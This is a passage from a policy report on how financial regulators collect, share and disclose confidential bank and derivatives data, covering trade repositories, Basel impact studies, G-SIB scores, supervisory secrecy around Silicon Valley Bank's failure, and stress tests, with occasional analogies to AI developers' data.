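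In 2019 the EU stopped requiring an international agreement. The European Commission can now grant access by deciding that the other country supervises its repositories properly, protects business secrets and gives EU authorities direct access in return. Britain kept a version of this after leaving the EU, with the Treasury making the decision, according to *Registration and Supervision of Trade Repositories*. A 2022 text from the Council of the EU still refers to the need for a Commission decision, but it is unclear whether the Commission has approved any country.

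### Why legal access was not enough

Even if every law allowed sharing, an authority that added the two repositories' records together could count the same trade twice. One record might call the seller "Bank B" and the other use the name of its London branch. Each repository might also give the trade its own number and describe the product in its own words. A computer would then count one $500 million trade as two, worth $1 billion in total. The 2015 review found that repositories' totals probably included this kind of double-counting.

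The remedy is a common code for each firm, trade and product. The code for firms, the Legal Entity Identifier, came first, and more than 330,000 organisations in 189 countries had one by the end of 2014. The codes for trades and products, the Unique Transaction Identifier and the Unique Product Identifier, were still under discussion in 2015. Without a product code, one authority had to infer which of its records were certain common types of interest rate contract. The United States and the EU began to require the product code only in 2024.

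Banks cannot avoid the secrecy laws by reporting a customer's Legal Entity Identifier instead of its name. Anyone can look up the code in a public database, so a law that forbids a bank to name its customer in effect forbids it to report the code too.

In 2014 the FSB studied how authorities might combine the world's records. The consultation draft, the FSB's *Feasibility study on approaches to aggregate OTC derivatives data* (2014), set out three options:

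- Repositories would send copies of their records to one central database.
- The records would stay where they were, and a central index would find and combine them on request.
- Each authority would continue to collect and combine whatever records it could get.

The final study strongly preferred the first two. One reason is that some authorities may see foreign firms' trades only with the names removed. A central body could replace "Bank B" with the same code in every country's records, so that users could add up its trades without knowing which bank it was. If each repository hid the name in its own way, users could not match the bank's records across repositories.

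A central system would also need more legal changes than bilateral sharing, because every repository's home country would have to let the data leave. The FSB said that work on the system should not wait for the common identifiers, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Feasibility study on approaches to aggregate OTC derivatives data* (2014). But it called for further work on law, governance and costs before any formal project began, and a year later that work was still unfinished. In 2018 the FSB encouraged authorities to sign more memoranda with one another. This was essentially the third option, which the FSB had earlier found could meet only part of their needs.

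### What the deadlines achieved

The 2015 review gave governments until June 2018 to remove the legal barriers and until the end of that year to stop masking in new reports. In June 2017, FSB (2017) reported significant action by the EU, France, Singapore and the United States but major gaps elsewhere. The position then improved:

| | November 2015 | September 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Full reporting of trades | Barriers widespread when another country's rules required the report | 22 of 25 members had no further action to take; Mexico and Saudi Arabia still had barriers, and China's position was unclear |
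| Masking | Five jurisdictions allowed it | The same five allowed it, two of them with an end date |
| Direct access for foreign authorities | Seven members, counting the EU as one, had a legal framework | Ten members, counting the EU as one, still offered only indirect access or set very difficult conditions |

These counts are somewhat generous. The FSB did not treat a consent requirement as a barrier if customers could give a standing consent. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association, which represents the industry, argued that the requirement was a barrier in itself, but the FSB considered this outside the scope of its work. The FSB also judged every member except China to have met its recommendation on access, including those that made foreign authorities go through the local regulator.

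Foreign authorities also did not always seek the access available to them. In 2015, several countries said that they could offer indirect access but that no foreign authority had asked for it. In 2018, some repositories still had no foreign applicants. Poor data may partly explain this, since some authorities had told the 2015 reviewers that they were waiting for better data before investing in the skills and tools to use it.

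The data were useful to domestic authorities much sooner. By 2015, one authority was already using its own country's reports to estimate how a firm's failure might spread to others. Governments have continued to add reporting duties. A&O Shearman's *ESMA consults on EMIR 3 Article 7d reporting* (2026) describes a new annual report on European firms' dealings with foreign clearing houses, which some firms consider unnecessary because they already report similar data.

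Reporting moved faster than sharing because a government could order its own firms to report, and its own regulators benefited from the data. Sharing the data required legislatures to relax secrecy laws largely for the benefit of foreign authorities. The G20's promise did not change those laws or prevent new ones that conflicted with its aims. The United States hosted the 2009 summit, but Congress passed the indemnity requirement in July 2010. Repealing the requirement and rewriting the rules took eight more years. Governments that want to share AI developers' data could avoid some of this delay by identifying the laws that block sharing before they announce an agreement.

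Naming the countries with barriers and setting deadlines probably helped more than the original promise. France changed its law within about a year of the 2015 review, and Singapore's change took effect in October 2018, four months late. The review was less of a factor in the American repeal, which came only a month later, because members of Congress had been seeking it since at least 2012.

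## Setting rules from confidential data: the Basel Committee's impact studies

The Basel Committee bases its rules partly on banks' confidential data, which it has no power to demand. It asks banks, through their national supervisors, to calculate how a draft rule would affect them. It calls this a quantitative impact study.

The studies have given the Committee usable estimates of how much capital its rules would require across the industry. They are less reliable for judging whether each bank has measured its risks properly, because the banks measure those risks themselves. When the Committee asked banks to assess identical portfolios, their answers varied widely.

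### From a draft rule to a published average

Suppose the Committee drafts a rule that raises the risk weight on one type of property loan from 50 to 60 percent. A bank with €100 billion of these loans currently counts them as €50 billion of risk-weighted assets. If it has to hold capital worth 8 percent of that, it needs €4 billion. Under the draft rule, it would need €4.8 billion. Outsiders cannot add up the effect across all banks, because published accounts rarely divide loans the way the draft does.

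The Committee issues a template workbook in which each bank enters the figures needed to compare the old and new rules. National supervisors collect and check the workbooks, and the Committee's secretariat in Basel pools the data. A small analysis team, including officials from member authorities, helps turn the data into averages and other summary figures. The Committee can then adjust the draft rules before finalizing them.

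The Committee now repeats the exercise every six months to track the effects of Basel III, its main set of reforms since the 2008 crisis. It publishes the workbook, instructions and data checks on its *Basel III monitoring and QIS* page, so outsiders can see exactly what banks have to calculate, but not the answers banks submit.

Tissot and Bese Goksu report that Committee members, too, typically receive only anonymised or combined results. One reason is national secrecy laws, since a supervisor in Brazil has no supervisory need for the files of a Swedish bank that does not operate there. Another is probably that members negotiate rules that affect their own countries' banks. A delegate who knew that a draft would badly hurt a foreign competitor of those banks might be tempted to support it.

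An average can still reveal a bank's confidential figure if it covers too few banks. If a table gives the average for two banks, each can work out the other's figure from its own. If one total covers twenty banks and another covers nineteen of them, readers can subtract to find the twentieth bank's figure. Statisticians usually leave out groups that are too small or merge them into larger ones. The Committee's monitoring reports merge countries into Europe, the Americas and the rest of the world. This protects banks in small countries, but it groups together Japan, India and South Africa, whose banks have little in common.

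### The 1.06 factor in Basel II

Basel II, which the Committee published in June 2004, let large banks use their own models to estimate the risk of their loans. The Committee wanted the total capital in the banking system to stay about the same, with some reward for banks that adopted the more advanced methods. Data from its third impact study suggested that the models would lower total capital too far, so the Committee multiplied their results by 1.06. If a bank's model produced €500 billion of risk-weighted assets for its loans, the bank had to count €530 billion. Because banks had to hold capital equal to 8 percent of risk-weighted assets, its required capital rose from €40 billion to €42.4 billion.

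The Committee called 1.06 its best estimate and planned to review it. The next results, from a study of 26 American banks, showed that Basel II would cut their total capital requirement by 15.5 percent. The change for individual banks ranged from a fall of 47 percent to a rise of 56 percent. American regulators postponed the rules and added limits on how far requirements could fall in the first years.

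The Committee's fifth study, published in June 2006, found a smaller drop in required capital, averaging 6.8 percent for large banks in the main industrial countries under the methods they were most likely to use. The Committee still kept the factor at 1.06, partly because banks had supplied the data when the economy was strong, which made their loans look safer than they would over a full economic cycle.

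That was a fair reading of the data but a questionable reason to leave the factor unchanged. If good times make risks look small, banks enter the next recession with too little capital. The financial crisis began a year later, when Basel II was barely in force, so the factor did not cause it. But the episode shows that a precise-looking number can mean little when all its data come from a few good years. The Committee dropped the factor in its 2017 reforms.

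### The €577 billion shortfall

After the crisis, the Committee wanted banks to hold more capital and to stop counting weak forms of it. Basel III focuses on common equity, mainly money from shareholders and retained profits, which can absorb losses while a bank is still operating. In December 2010 the Committee published a study of 263 banks, using their figures from the end of 2009. Under the new definitions, the average common equity ratio of the large international banks fell from 11.1 percent to 5.7 percent.

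The Committee also calculated that the large banks were €165 billion short of the new minimum of 4.5 percent and €577 billion short of 7 percent, the level that includes an extra buffer. Their combined profits after tax in 2009 were €209 billion, so closing the larger gap would have taken nearly three years of profits at that level, with no dividends.

An average capital ratio can hide shortfalls at individual banks. Suppose three banks each have €1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets, with capital ratios of 5, 7 and 12 percent. Their average is 8 percent, above the 7 percent threshold, but the first bank still needs another €20 billion, and the third bank's surplus does not help it. The Committee added up the shortfalls only at banks below the threshold, so it could publish the size of the problem without naming any of them.

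The study could not determine how much capital would make banks safe, so the Committee separately examined banks' losses in past crises. The impact study was more useful in deciding how quickly banks could reach the new levels. After seeing preliminary results, governors and heads of supervision agreed in September 2010 on the 7 percent figure and a transition lasting until 2019. The public received the full results three months later.

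The calculation behind the €577 billion assumed that banks would not respond, so it was not a forecast. In practice, they kept profits, raised money and changed their businesses. The Basel Committee's *Basel III Monitoring Report* (March 2026) found that common equity at a consistent group of large banks grew from €1,203 billion in June 2011 to €3,029 billion in June 2025.

### The latest monitoring results

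The most recent results, published in September 2026, use data from the end of 2025. According to *Basileia III* (Alves 2026), a Portuguese newspaper report, the final rules would raise large international banks' minimum requirement for Tier 1 capital (common equity and some similar instruments) by 2.2 percent. The banks' average common equity ratio was 13.9 percent, and their combined capital shortfall was €1.2 billion, which is negligible relative to their €69.2 trillion in assets.

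The 2.2 percent was up from 1.7 percent six months earlier, but the Committee attributed most of the rise to a larger sample. The assets of the large banks in the study grew from €58.9 trillion to €69.2 trillion in those six months, far more than banks normally grow in half a year. Anyone comparing two reports therefore has to check how much of a difference comes from changes in the sample. Some of the Committee's charts avoid this problem by including only banks that reported throughout.

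The March report covered 150 banks, which it divided into two groups. Group 1 consists of internationally active banks with more than €3 billion of Tier 1 capital, including 29 G-SIBs, and Group 2 is everyone else. Banking Day's *'Most' banks pass Basel III monitoring* and the Basel Committee's *Highlights of the Basel III monitoring exercise as of 31 December 2024* (2025) give the numbers for two earlier rounds, which show where the sample has shrunk:

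| Date of the data | Group 1 | Group 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2009 | 94 | 169 | 263 |
| End of 2013 | 102 | 125 | 227 |
| End of 2024 | 116 | 60 | 176 |
| June 2025 | 101 | 49 | 150 |

Nearly all of the long-term decline is among the smaller banks. The Committee describes the submissions as voluntary, although some countries also use data that banks already have to report. In some countries every Group 1 bank takes part, so the results for large banks are fairly representative. The results for smaller banks now come from 49 banks, and banks with the staff to fill in the workbook may not be typical.

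The effects also differed widely between regions. In the March report, the final rules raised requirements by 1.7 percent overall. They raised them by 1.0 percent for large European banks and 3.9 percent for those in the rest of the world, but lowered them by 1.7 percent in the Americas. The average for G-SIBs is also unstable. It was 0.4 percent in the March report, but Mok (2026) reports 1.8 percent for the end of 2025 in *Basel III capital hit on G-Sibs jumps sixfold in H2 2025*.

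### G-SIB scores, which anyone can check

The Committee also uses banks' data each year to score how much damage each bank's failure could do to the world financial system. For these scores, it publishes almost everything. Its *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* page has the formula, the cut-off and each bank's figures, so an outsider can recompute the scores.

The score covers five categories: size, cross-border business, links to other financial firms, complexity, and services that other banks would struggle to replace, such as payments. For each indicator, the Committee divides the bank's figure by the total for a sample of the world's largest banks and expresses the result in basis points, or hundredths of a percent. The sample's total exposures, the measure of size, were €110,585 billion at the end of 2025. A bank with €3,318 billion of exposures has 3 percent of that, so it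 scores 300 for size. The final score is the average of the five category scores, with the score for hard-to-replace services capped at 500.

Suppose a bank scores 300 for size, 250 for cross-border business, 280 for links, 270 for complexity and 700 for services. The cap reduces the 700 to 500, so the average is 320. Banks with 130 or more are G-SIBs, and each further 100 points puts a bank in a higher bucket with a larger capital requirement. At 320, the bank must add 1.5 percentage points to its common equity ratio. Without the cap, it would score 360 and have to add 2 points.

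In a 2015 brief, the US Office of Financial Research used public data for the end of 2013 to calculate a score of 505 for JPMorgan Chase, the highest in the United States. That score fell in the fourth bucket, which adds 2.5 percentage points to a bank's capital requirement, and the official list had also put JPMorgan there. Supervisors can use their judgement to place a bank in a different bucket from the one its score indicates, so the two may not always match.

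The Committee can be this open because the indicators are totals for a whole bank. They show how much a bank lends and trades, but not which borrowers are in trouble or what the bank's examiners think. Openness also makes sense because the result is a costly obligation for a named bank, which will want to check the calculation. It also lets outsiders spot mistakes. The Committee's November 2025 version of the page put the sample's total exposures at the end of 2024 at €112,282 billion, but the current version has €111,282 billion. A difference of exactly €1,000 billion looks like a typing error, though the Committee may have revised the data.

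A public formula also lets banks lower their scores by adjusting their business just before the end of the year. The brief rise in repo clearing in December 2025 may be an example. The Basel Committee (2026) finalised measures against this "window dressing" in October, after proposing in 2024 to use averages over the year instead of year-end figures. It is also consulting on the wider method. Walker (2026) calculates in *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting* that a higher size threshold could free 24 banks from reporting, about 60 percent of an additional group that the Committee tracks but does not score. Outsiders would lose comparable figures on those banks, but the G-SIBs' scores would not change.

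### Whether the banks' answers are right

Banks have a reason to exaggerate a rule's impact in these studies, since the Committee is more likely to soften or delay a rule that looks expensive. It is hard to tell how often they do. Open Risk Manual's *BCBS D500*, a summary of the Committee's April 2020 report, describes two global systemically important banks whose estimates for new rules on trading losses rested on "overly conservative assumptions". The Committee replaced these banks' estimates with zero change. With the banks' own figures, the estimated increase in requirements would have been 2.8 percent.

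These banks may have been cautious, because banks often assume the worst before they have built the systems for a new rule. The Committee was right to keep two doubtful answers from distorting the average, but the zero it used instead was also a guess.

Supervisors can compare a bank's estimates with its regular reports, but this works best for rules already in force. The Basel Committee's *Frequently asked questions on Basel III monitoring* notes that banks may no longer have to supply separate data on those rules, because supervisors already collect that data. The Committee therefore depends most on banks' own estimates when a rule is still a draft, which is also when banks have the most to gain from exaggerating. Honest mistakes also get through, and in November 2025 the Committee had to reissue a set of results after one jurisdiction corrected its data.

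An ordinary impact study also cannot show why two banks report different risks. If Bank A's model gives its company loans an average risk weight of 30 percent and Bank B's gives 60 percent, Bank A may have safer customers or a more generous model. Someone comparing AI developers' own safety tests would face the same ambiguity. In 2013 the Committee published exercises that removed this ambiguity for banks by giving them all the same portfolio to assess.

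In one exercise on trading, banks ran their models on the same hypothetical portfolios and reported how much capital they would need. For the most diversified portfolio, the answers ranged from €13.4 million to €34.2 million. Part of the gap arose because some supervisors required banks to multiply their models' results by a larger factor than other supervisors did.

In the other exercise, 32 banks assessed the same governments, banks and large companies as borrowers. They mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but disagreed about how likely each was to default and how much the lender would lose if it did. The Committee estimated how much these differences would change a capital ratio of 10 percent. For 22 of the banks, the change was no more than one percentage point either way, but for the most extreme it was about two points. Two banks with the same loans and the same capital could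 therefore report ratios of roughly 8 and 12 percent.

The exercises could not show which banks had estimated risk correctly, because large companies and governments default so rarely that even a careful bank has few cases to work from. The published reports did not name the banks, so investors could not tell whose ratios to distrust, although supervisors could follow up with the outliers.

The disagreement strengthened the case for limiting how far a bank's models can lower its risk-weighted assets. Under the 2017 reforms, a bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5 percent of what the Committee's standard method would produce. If the standard method gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank has to count €72.5 billion. In the March 2026 report, this floor was the main source of higher risk-based requirements for Group 2 banks. The floor is crude,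 because it can penalise a bank whose loans are safe, but a supervisor can apply it without deciding whose model is correct.

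## Deciding what the public may see: supervisory findings and required disclosures

The floor on banks' models is part of what the Basel Committee calls Pillar 1, the minimum capital that every bank must hold. A general rule cannot cover every problem at a particular bank, such as a board that ignores its own risk limits. Under Pillar 2, the supervisor therefore reviews each bank separately and can demand more capital or better management. Under Pillar 3, the bank publishes figures on its risks in fixed templates, so that outsiders can compare it with other banks.

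Supervisors once kept nearly all the results of Pillar 2 secret. The ECB now publishes one important number for each large euro area bank, while American supervisors still keep their ratings secret, even from a bank's own shareholders. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in March 2023 tested the American approach, and suggests that supervisors have good reason to withhold current findings about a bank from the public, but not to keep them secret for decades or from every independent reviewer.

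### What a euro area bank reveals

Pillar 3 gives banks little choice over the format of their disclosures. *DIS75 Macroprudential supervisory measures* (2023), Better Regulation's reprint of a chapter of the Basel rules, includes a template that divides a bank's lending to private borrowers by country. Another template lists the indicators behind a G-SIB's score, although national authorities decide whether the bank must also publish a more detailed breakdown.

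TwentyFour Asset Management's *European bank capital requirements* explains that Pillar 2 addresses risks the standard rules don't cover, such as weak internal governance. Each year, the ECB reviews each bank and sets a binding capital requirement, plus non-binding guidance on how much more the bank should hold in case of a downturn. It also scores the bank and can tell it to fix particular weaknesses.

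BNP Paribas, a large French bank, shows where the line falls. Its capital figures for 2026 are from Particle.news' *ECB Sets 2025 SREP Capital Benchmarks for Major Euro Banks*:

| Result of the review | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Pillar 2 requirement | 1.73 percent of risk-weighted assets |
| Minimum common equity ratio, all rules combined | 10.44 percent |
| Pillar 2 guidance | Only that it falls in the lowest range, 0 to 1 percent |
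| Supervisory score | Nothing about BNP Paribas, only an average for all banks |
| Weaknesses the bank has to fix | Nothing about BNP Paribas, only the most common subjects |

Investors can learn little about any one bank from the averages. The mean score in the 2024 review was 2.6 on a scale from 1 (best) to 4, according to Forvis Mazars' *ECB 2024 aggregated SREP results report*. For the 105 banks in its 2025 review, ECB (2025) reported only that its demands for improvement mainly concerned credit risk, governance and capital adequacy.

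Banks can choose to reveal more. The Lithuanian bank Artea bankas (2025) announced both its requirement of 2.55 percent and its exact guidance of 1.75 percent. Its guidance was above the 2026 average of 1.1 percent, so the bank was not just publicizing a low figure.

### Why the requirement is public and the guidance is not

The ECB first published individual banks' capital requirements in January 2020. The list included all of the 109 largest lenders except one that had refused consent, according to Central Banking's *ECB reveals large banks’ individual capital requirements*. Agence Europe reported that the figures ranged from 0.75 percent for a French mortgage funding company to 3.5 percent for Ulster Bank. New EU rules were due to make large banks disclose these figures from 2021 anyway.

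Investors have a strong claim to know a bank's capital requirement because it is binding. A bank that gets too close to its minimum faces limits on dividends and on interest payments on some of its bonds, so anyone buying those bonds needs to know how close the bank is.

A bank that falls below the guidance faces closer supervision but not automatic limits on payments. If the ECB published the exact figure, investors would probably treat it as another minimum and punish a bank for falling below it, even though it had broken no rule. According to GlobalCapital's *Pillar 2*, regulators might also argue that secrecy gives them room to help a struggling bank recover without frightening the market.

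But investors can sometimes work out a bank's unpublished guidance. Suppose a bank's Pillar 2 figure was 3 percent last year, before the ECB split it into a requirement and guidance, and this year's requirement is 2 percent. The guidance is then probably about 1 percent. GlobalCapital found that this subtraction seemed to work for UniCredit and KBC, and that each bank that published its guidance would put more pressure on those that did not. A range like the one for BNP Paribas is a sensible compromise, since it shows roughly how worried the ECB is without creating a new threshold.

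### Secret ratings in the United States

American examiners rate each bank from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient) on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, whose initials spell CAMELS. They also give the bank an overall rating, which is not a simple average of the six. Holding companies with more than $100 billion in assets receive separate ratings for capital, liquidity and governance.

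A poor rating can raise a bank's deposit insurance premiums and hurt its chances of merger approval, according to *Modernizing supervision and regulation* (Bowman, 2026). Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, also said that bank employees face criminal penalties for disclosing confidential supervisory information without approval. A bank therefore cannot advertise a good rating or publicly contest a bad one.

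The public sees only aggregate figures for supervisory ratings. Two-thirds of the largest US banks had unsatisfactory ratings in the first half of 2024, although most of them met every expectation for capital and liquidity, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Bowman Says Big Banks' Secret Ratings Will Be Reviewed* (2025). The Fed's Bowman called this an "odd mismatch". Examiners may have been too harsh about management, or they may have found real problems that don't show up in capital ratios. Outsiders can't tell which without seeing the findings behind the ratings.

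### What examiners knew about Silicon Valley Bank

SVB served technology companies and their investors. Its parent company tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as customers deposited money they had raised. The bank put much of this money into long-term bonds. Most of the deposits were too large for deposit insurance to cover fully. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value and customers began to withdraw.

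The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, one of the 12 regional banks in the Federal Reserve System, supervised SVB. When SVB failed, its examiners had 31 open findings against the bank and its parent, about triple the number at similar firms, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review. The ratings were much kinder than the findings:

| Subject | What examiners told the bank or its parent | Rating of the bank |
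|---|---|---|
| Liquidity | November 2021: its practices were "below supervisory expectations" | Strong until August 2022, then satisfactory |
| Management | May 2022: its risk-management program "is not effective" | Satisfactory until August 2022, then less than satisfactory |
| Interest rate risk | November 2022: its simulations "are not reliable" | Satisfactory until it failed |

SVB had exceeded its own limits on long-term interest rate risk on and off since 2017. Examiners noticed deficiencies in this area in 2020 and 2021 but gave the bank only informal comments. They issued a formal finding in November 2022 and planned a downgrade but had not finished it when the bank failed.

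Supervisors were also slow to act on governance. In autumn 2021 the San Francisco team considered a "deficient" rating, but they and their colleagues in Washington decided they lacked support for it, because the previous team had rated SVB's parent satisfactory only months earlier. After the August 2022 downgrade, supervisors began drafting a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement agreement with the bank, and were still drafting it when the bank failed more than seven months later.

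According to the Federal Reserve, the SVB team sent senior officials a memo on December 1, 2022, reporting that clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year. The team warned that selling bonds to cover further withdrawals could cause large losses. In mid-February 2023, a briefing for the Federal Reserve Board named SVB's parent as an example of a large firm with "significant safety and soundness risks".

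The Board also rates the regional banks' work, and those ratings were secret as well. Its staff rated San Francisco's supervision of large banks "Strong" for 2022 and credited the SVB team with "superior ability".

### What investors could see

Investors saw none of these findings, but they could see much of the danger in SVB's annual report for 2022. It disclosed about $15 billion of unrealised losses on bonds the bank planned to hold to maturity, against about $16 billion of equity. Having to sell those bonds would have wiped out nearly all of that equity.

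The capital ratio barely reflected this because it did not count losses on bonds that SVB planned to keep. After the Federal Reserve relaxed its rules in 2019, SVB's parent could also leave out losses on bonds it was ready to sell. Counting this second group of losses would have lowered the parent's regulatory capital by $1.9 billion at the end of 2022.

SVB's parent was also not due to face its first supervisory stress test until 2024. Under the older rules, it would have had to meet a standard for cash and easily sold assets. The Federal Reserve calculated that it would have been about 9 percent short in December 2022, though the firm might have behaved differently under those rules. A shortfall on a standard measure is easier to notice than a loss in the notes to the accounts.

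On March 8, 2023, SVB's parent announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss and wanted to raise $2.25 billion in capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected to lose another $100 billion on March 10, when California's regulator closed the bank. Together, the actual and expected withdrawals were about 85 percent of the bank's deposits. By comparison, Washington Mutual lost $19 billion over 16 days before it failed in 2008.

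### What the Federal Reserve released afterwards

On April 28, 2023, the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of Silicon Valley Bank's (SVB's) failure with more than two dozen confidential documents, including supervisory letters and examination results. The *Preface* (2023) cites the "exceptional nature of these events" as the reason for releasing them. Staff who had not supervised SVB wrote the review in under seven weeks, but they worked for the institution they were judging.

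The Federal Reserve's reviewers concluded that supervisors had not fully understood the weaknesses of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) and had been too slow to make the bank fix the ones they found. They also blamed the bank's managers, looser rules and a shift in policy that led examiners to gather more evidence before acting. The Federal Reserve's inspector general likewise noted that the bank's ratings had not fallen until August 2022 despite known weaknesses (Federal Reserve OIG (2023)).

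Because the documents were public, critics could use them to challenge the Federal Reserve's account. Testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued that examiners had been "plenty assertive", but about the wrong risks. The list of open findings partly supports this. Fifteen of the 31 concerned technology, data or outside suppliers, six concerned liquidity and only one concerned interest rate risk. But the liquidity findings dated from November 2021, 16 months before the bank failed, and examiners had marked two of them for immediate attention. They had identified one of the dangers that brought down the bank, but did not make the bank fix it in time.

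### Changes to the American rules since 2025

In October 2025 the Federal Reserve published its operating principles for supervision for the first time, which tell examiners to focus on material financial risks. In December it released a manual its staff use for the largest banks. Both documents describe how examiners should work, but neither discloses their findings. Bowman said in January 2026 that the Federal Reserve was also reviewing when banks could share confidential supervisory information, partly because secrecy can "shield abusive supervisory behaviors".

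The OCC and FDIC proposals go further. According to Morrison Foerster, the FDIC would let a bank share confidential supervisory findings with technology partners and with any shareholder that owns more than half of the bank's voting stock. The OCC would let banks share them with non-profits such as trade associations, and this might help academic research. Most outside recipients would have to sign confidentiality agreements that the agencies could enforce in court.

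The OCC would also delete its rule's reference to criminal penalties. It believes the threat of prosecution discourages banks from even asking permission to disclose, and that recent court decisions make it uncertain when prosecutors would bring such a case. It is unclear whether either agency has adopted a final rule.

Regulators are also changing the ratings. In 2026 they proposed putting less emphasis on management in CAMELS, and the comment period closed in August, according to Mondaq's *CAMELS Reform Arrives*. Bowman blames SVB's failure partly on examiners who spread their attention too widely, and the list of findings makes that plausible. But management was the only one of SVB's six component ratings that examiners had lowered below satisfactory before the bank failed.

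None of these changes would have warned SVB's depositors. They would mainly give banks more freedom to share confidential supervisory information, and a bank has good reason to share it if it thinks its examiners are too harsh, but no reason to if they are too lenient. The same problem applies to Senator Hagerty's suggestion, described in Dinsmore's *FDIC Moves to Modernize Confidential Information Disclosure Rules*, that banks be able to show this information in confidence to members of Congress.

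### What the failure supports

SVB's last days strengthen the argument that publishing bad news can cause a run. If the Federal Reserve had announced the downgrade in August 2022, large depositors might well have withdrawn their money then. The warning might instead have pushed the bank to raise capital while it still could, but a supervisor would take a big risk by relying on that.

Publishing the ratings would also have done harm before the downgrade. Until August 2022, depositors would have read that SVB's liquidity was strong, even though examiners had told the bank nine months earlier that its handling of liquidity was inadequate. Publishing the examiners' findings would have informed depositors better but also frightened them more.

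The SVB case gives less support to the candour argument. Examiners had obtained the evidence they needed on liquidity and governance but had trouble acting on it. Bankers might be less open if they expected every document to be published quickly, but the SVB release cannot show whether this is true, because outsiders do not see what other banks have told their examiners since then.

The strongest case against secrecy is that nobody outside the supervisory agencies and the bank could see that serious findings had been unresolved for more than a year. Publishing old files would help, but both agencies propose waiting 25 years, by which time most of the officials responsible will have retired. If files are released only after a failure, the public can read about the bank where waiting went wrong but not about banks where supervisors waited and managers fixed the problem, so it cannot judge how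 often waiting works.

An independent reviewer who regularly checked the oldest and most serious findings could have asked why those at SVB were still open, without telling depositors anything. The inspector general could have done this, but published its review of SVB in September 2023, six months after the bank failed.

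## Publishing results bank by bank: stress tests

American supervisors keep their ratings of individual banks secret, but every June the Federal Reserve publishes an estimate of how much each large bank would lose in a severe recession. The estimate comes from a stress test, a calculation of how a bank's capital ratio would change in a specified recession or market shock. Because the calculation uses confidential records of the bank's loans, outsiders have to decide whether to believe the result without being able to repeat the calculation.

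Investors largely believed the results of the first American stress test, in 2009, and the test helped end a panic. Some banks that passed the European tests of 2010 and 2011 needed rescuing within months. American regulators reported a large problem while the government had money ready to fix it, and that probably mattered more than how much detail regulators published about each test.

### One bank, step by step

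The supervisor first writes a scenario. In the scenario for the 2026 American test, unemployment rose to 10 percent, house prices fell by 30 percent and share prices fell by 58 percent (Federal Reserve, 2026). Banks with large trading businesses also faced a sudden market shock and the failure of their largest trading partner.

Each bank then sends the supervisor confidential data on its loans, securities and trades. Large American banks report their mortgages and credit cards loan by loan.

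Models use the scenario and the data to estimate losses. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) describes 21 of them, which together project each bank's capital ratio over nine quarters. Many rely on past patterns, such as how much defaults rose when unemployment rose.

Take an invented bank with $48 billion of common equity and $400 billion of risk-weighted assets, a capital ratio of 12 percent. The models might project these loan losses:

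| Type of loan | Amount | Share that defaults | Share of each defaulted loan lost | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | $200 billion | 5% | 30% | $3.0 billion |
| Credit cards | $50 billion | 20% | 80% | $8.0 billion |
| Commercial property | $80 billion | 15% | 40% | $4.8 billion |
| Other company loans | $120 billion | 10% | 40% | $4.8 billion |
| Total | $450 billion | | | $20.6 billion |

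Suppose the market shock costs the bank another $5.4 billion, which brings its losses to $26 billion, and the bank earns $14 billion before losses over the nine quarters. Ignoring tax, its equity falls by $12 billion to $36 billion. The Federal Reserve assumes that the bank does not shrink, so that it cannot pass the test by refusing to lend. Risk-weighted assets therefore stay at $400 billion, and the capital ratio falls to 9 percent.

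Someone also has to challenge the numbers. The Federal Reserve runs its own models, so it mainly needs to check the banks' data. In the European tests, which the EBA coordinates, the banks calculate their own losses under common rules and supervisors question the results. Suppose the invented bank had predicted that only 15 percent of its card loans would default. Its card losses would be $6 billion instead of $8 billion, and its final ratio would be 9.5 percent. A supervisor who can see that similar banks predict about 20 percent can tell the bank to recalculate, whereas an outsider who has only this bank's figures would have no reason to object.

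Finally, the supervisor publishes the results under the bank's name. Readers learn the projected ratio, losses, revenues and expenses, but nothing about individual borrowers.

In the United States the result also affects how much capital a bank must hold. Since 2020, each bank's "stress capital buffer" has been the fall in its capital ratio in the test plus a year of planned dividends, with a floor of 2.5 percent. If the invented bank plans to pay $2 billion in dividends, or 0.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets, its buffer is 3.5 percent. Adding the basic minimum of 4.5 percent brings its requirement to 8 percent, or $32 billion. A G-SIB would have to hold more.

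### The American test of 2009

By the autumn of 2008, investors could not tell which American banks would survive their mortgage losses, and assumed the worst about all of them. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve responded by testing the 19 firms they considered most important. Ten of the 19 had to raise a total of $75 billion within six months (Barr, 2025, *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*). The government was ready to supply the capital if private investors would not.

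Nine of the ten raised private money in time. The tenth, the car-loan company GMAC, took more money from the Treasury. Bank shares swung wildly before the announcement in May 2009 but recovered afterwards, and the cost of insuring large banks' debts fell to its level before the worst of the crisis.

Barr worked at the Treasury in 2009, so he is partly judging his own programme. The government had also guaranteed banks' borrowing, and the stock market had begun to recover in March, so the test does not deserve all the credit. But private investors probably would not have put so much into those nine banks if they had thought the stated needs were far too low.

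The scenario assumed average unemployment of 8.9 percent in 2009, slightly below the actual figure of 9.3 percent. The loss estimates were much harsher. Supervisors assumed that banks would lose about 9 percent of their loans over two years, more than in the worst years of the 1930s. Anyone judging a stress test should therefore look at the losses as well as the recession that is supposed to cause them.

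### The European tests of 2010 and 2011

European supervisors tested far more banks and found far less wrong with them. Ireland's central bank ran its own test in between, with very different results:

| Test | Banks tested | Banks short of capital | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, May 2009 | 19 | 10 | $75 billion |
| Europe, July 2010 | 91 | 7 | €3.5 billion |
| Ireland, March 2011 | 4 | 4 | €24 billion |
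| Europe, July 2011 | 90 | 8 | €2.5 billion |

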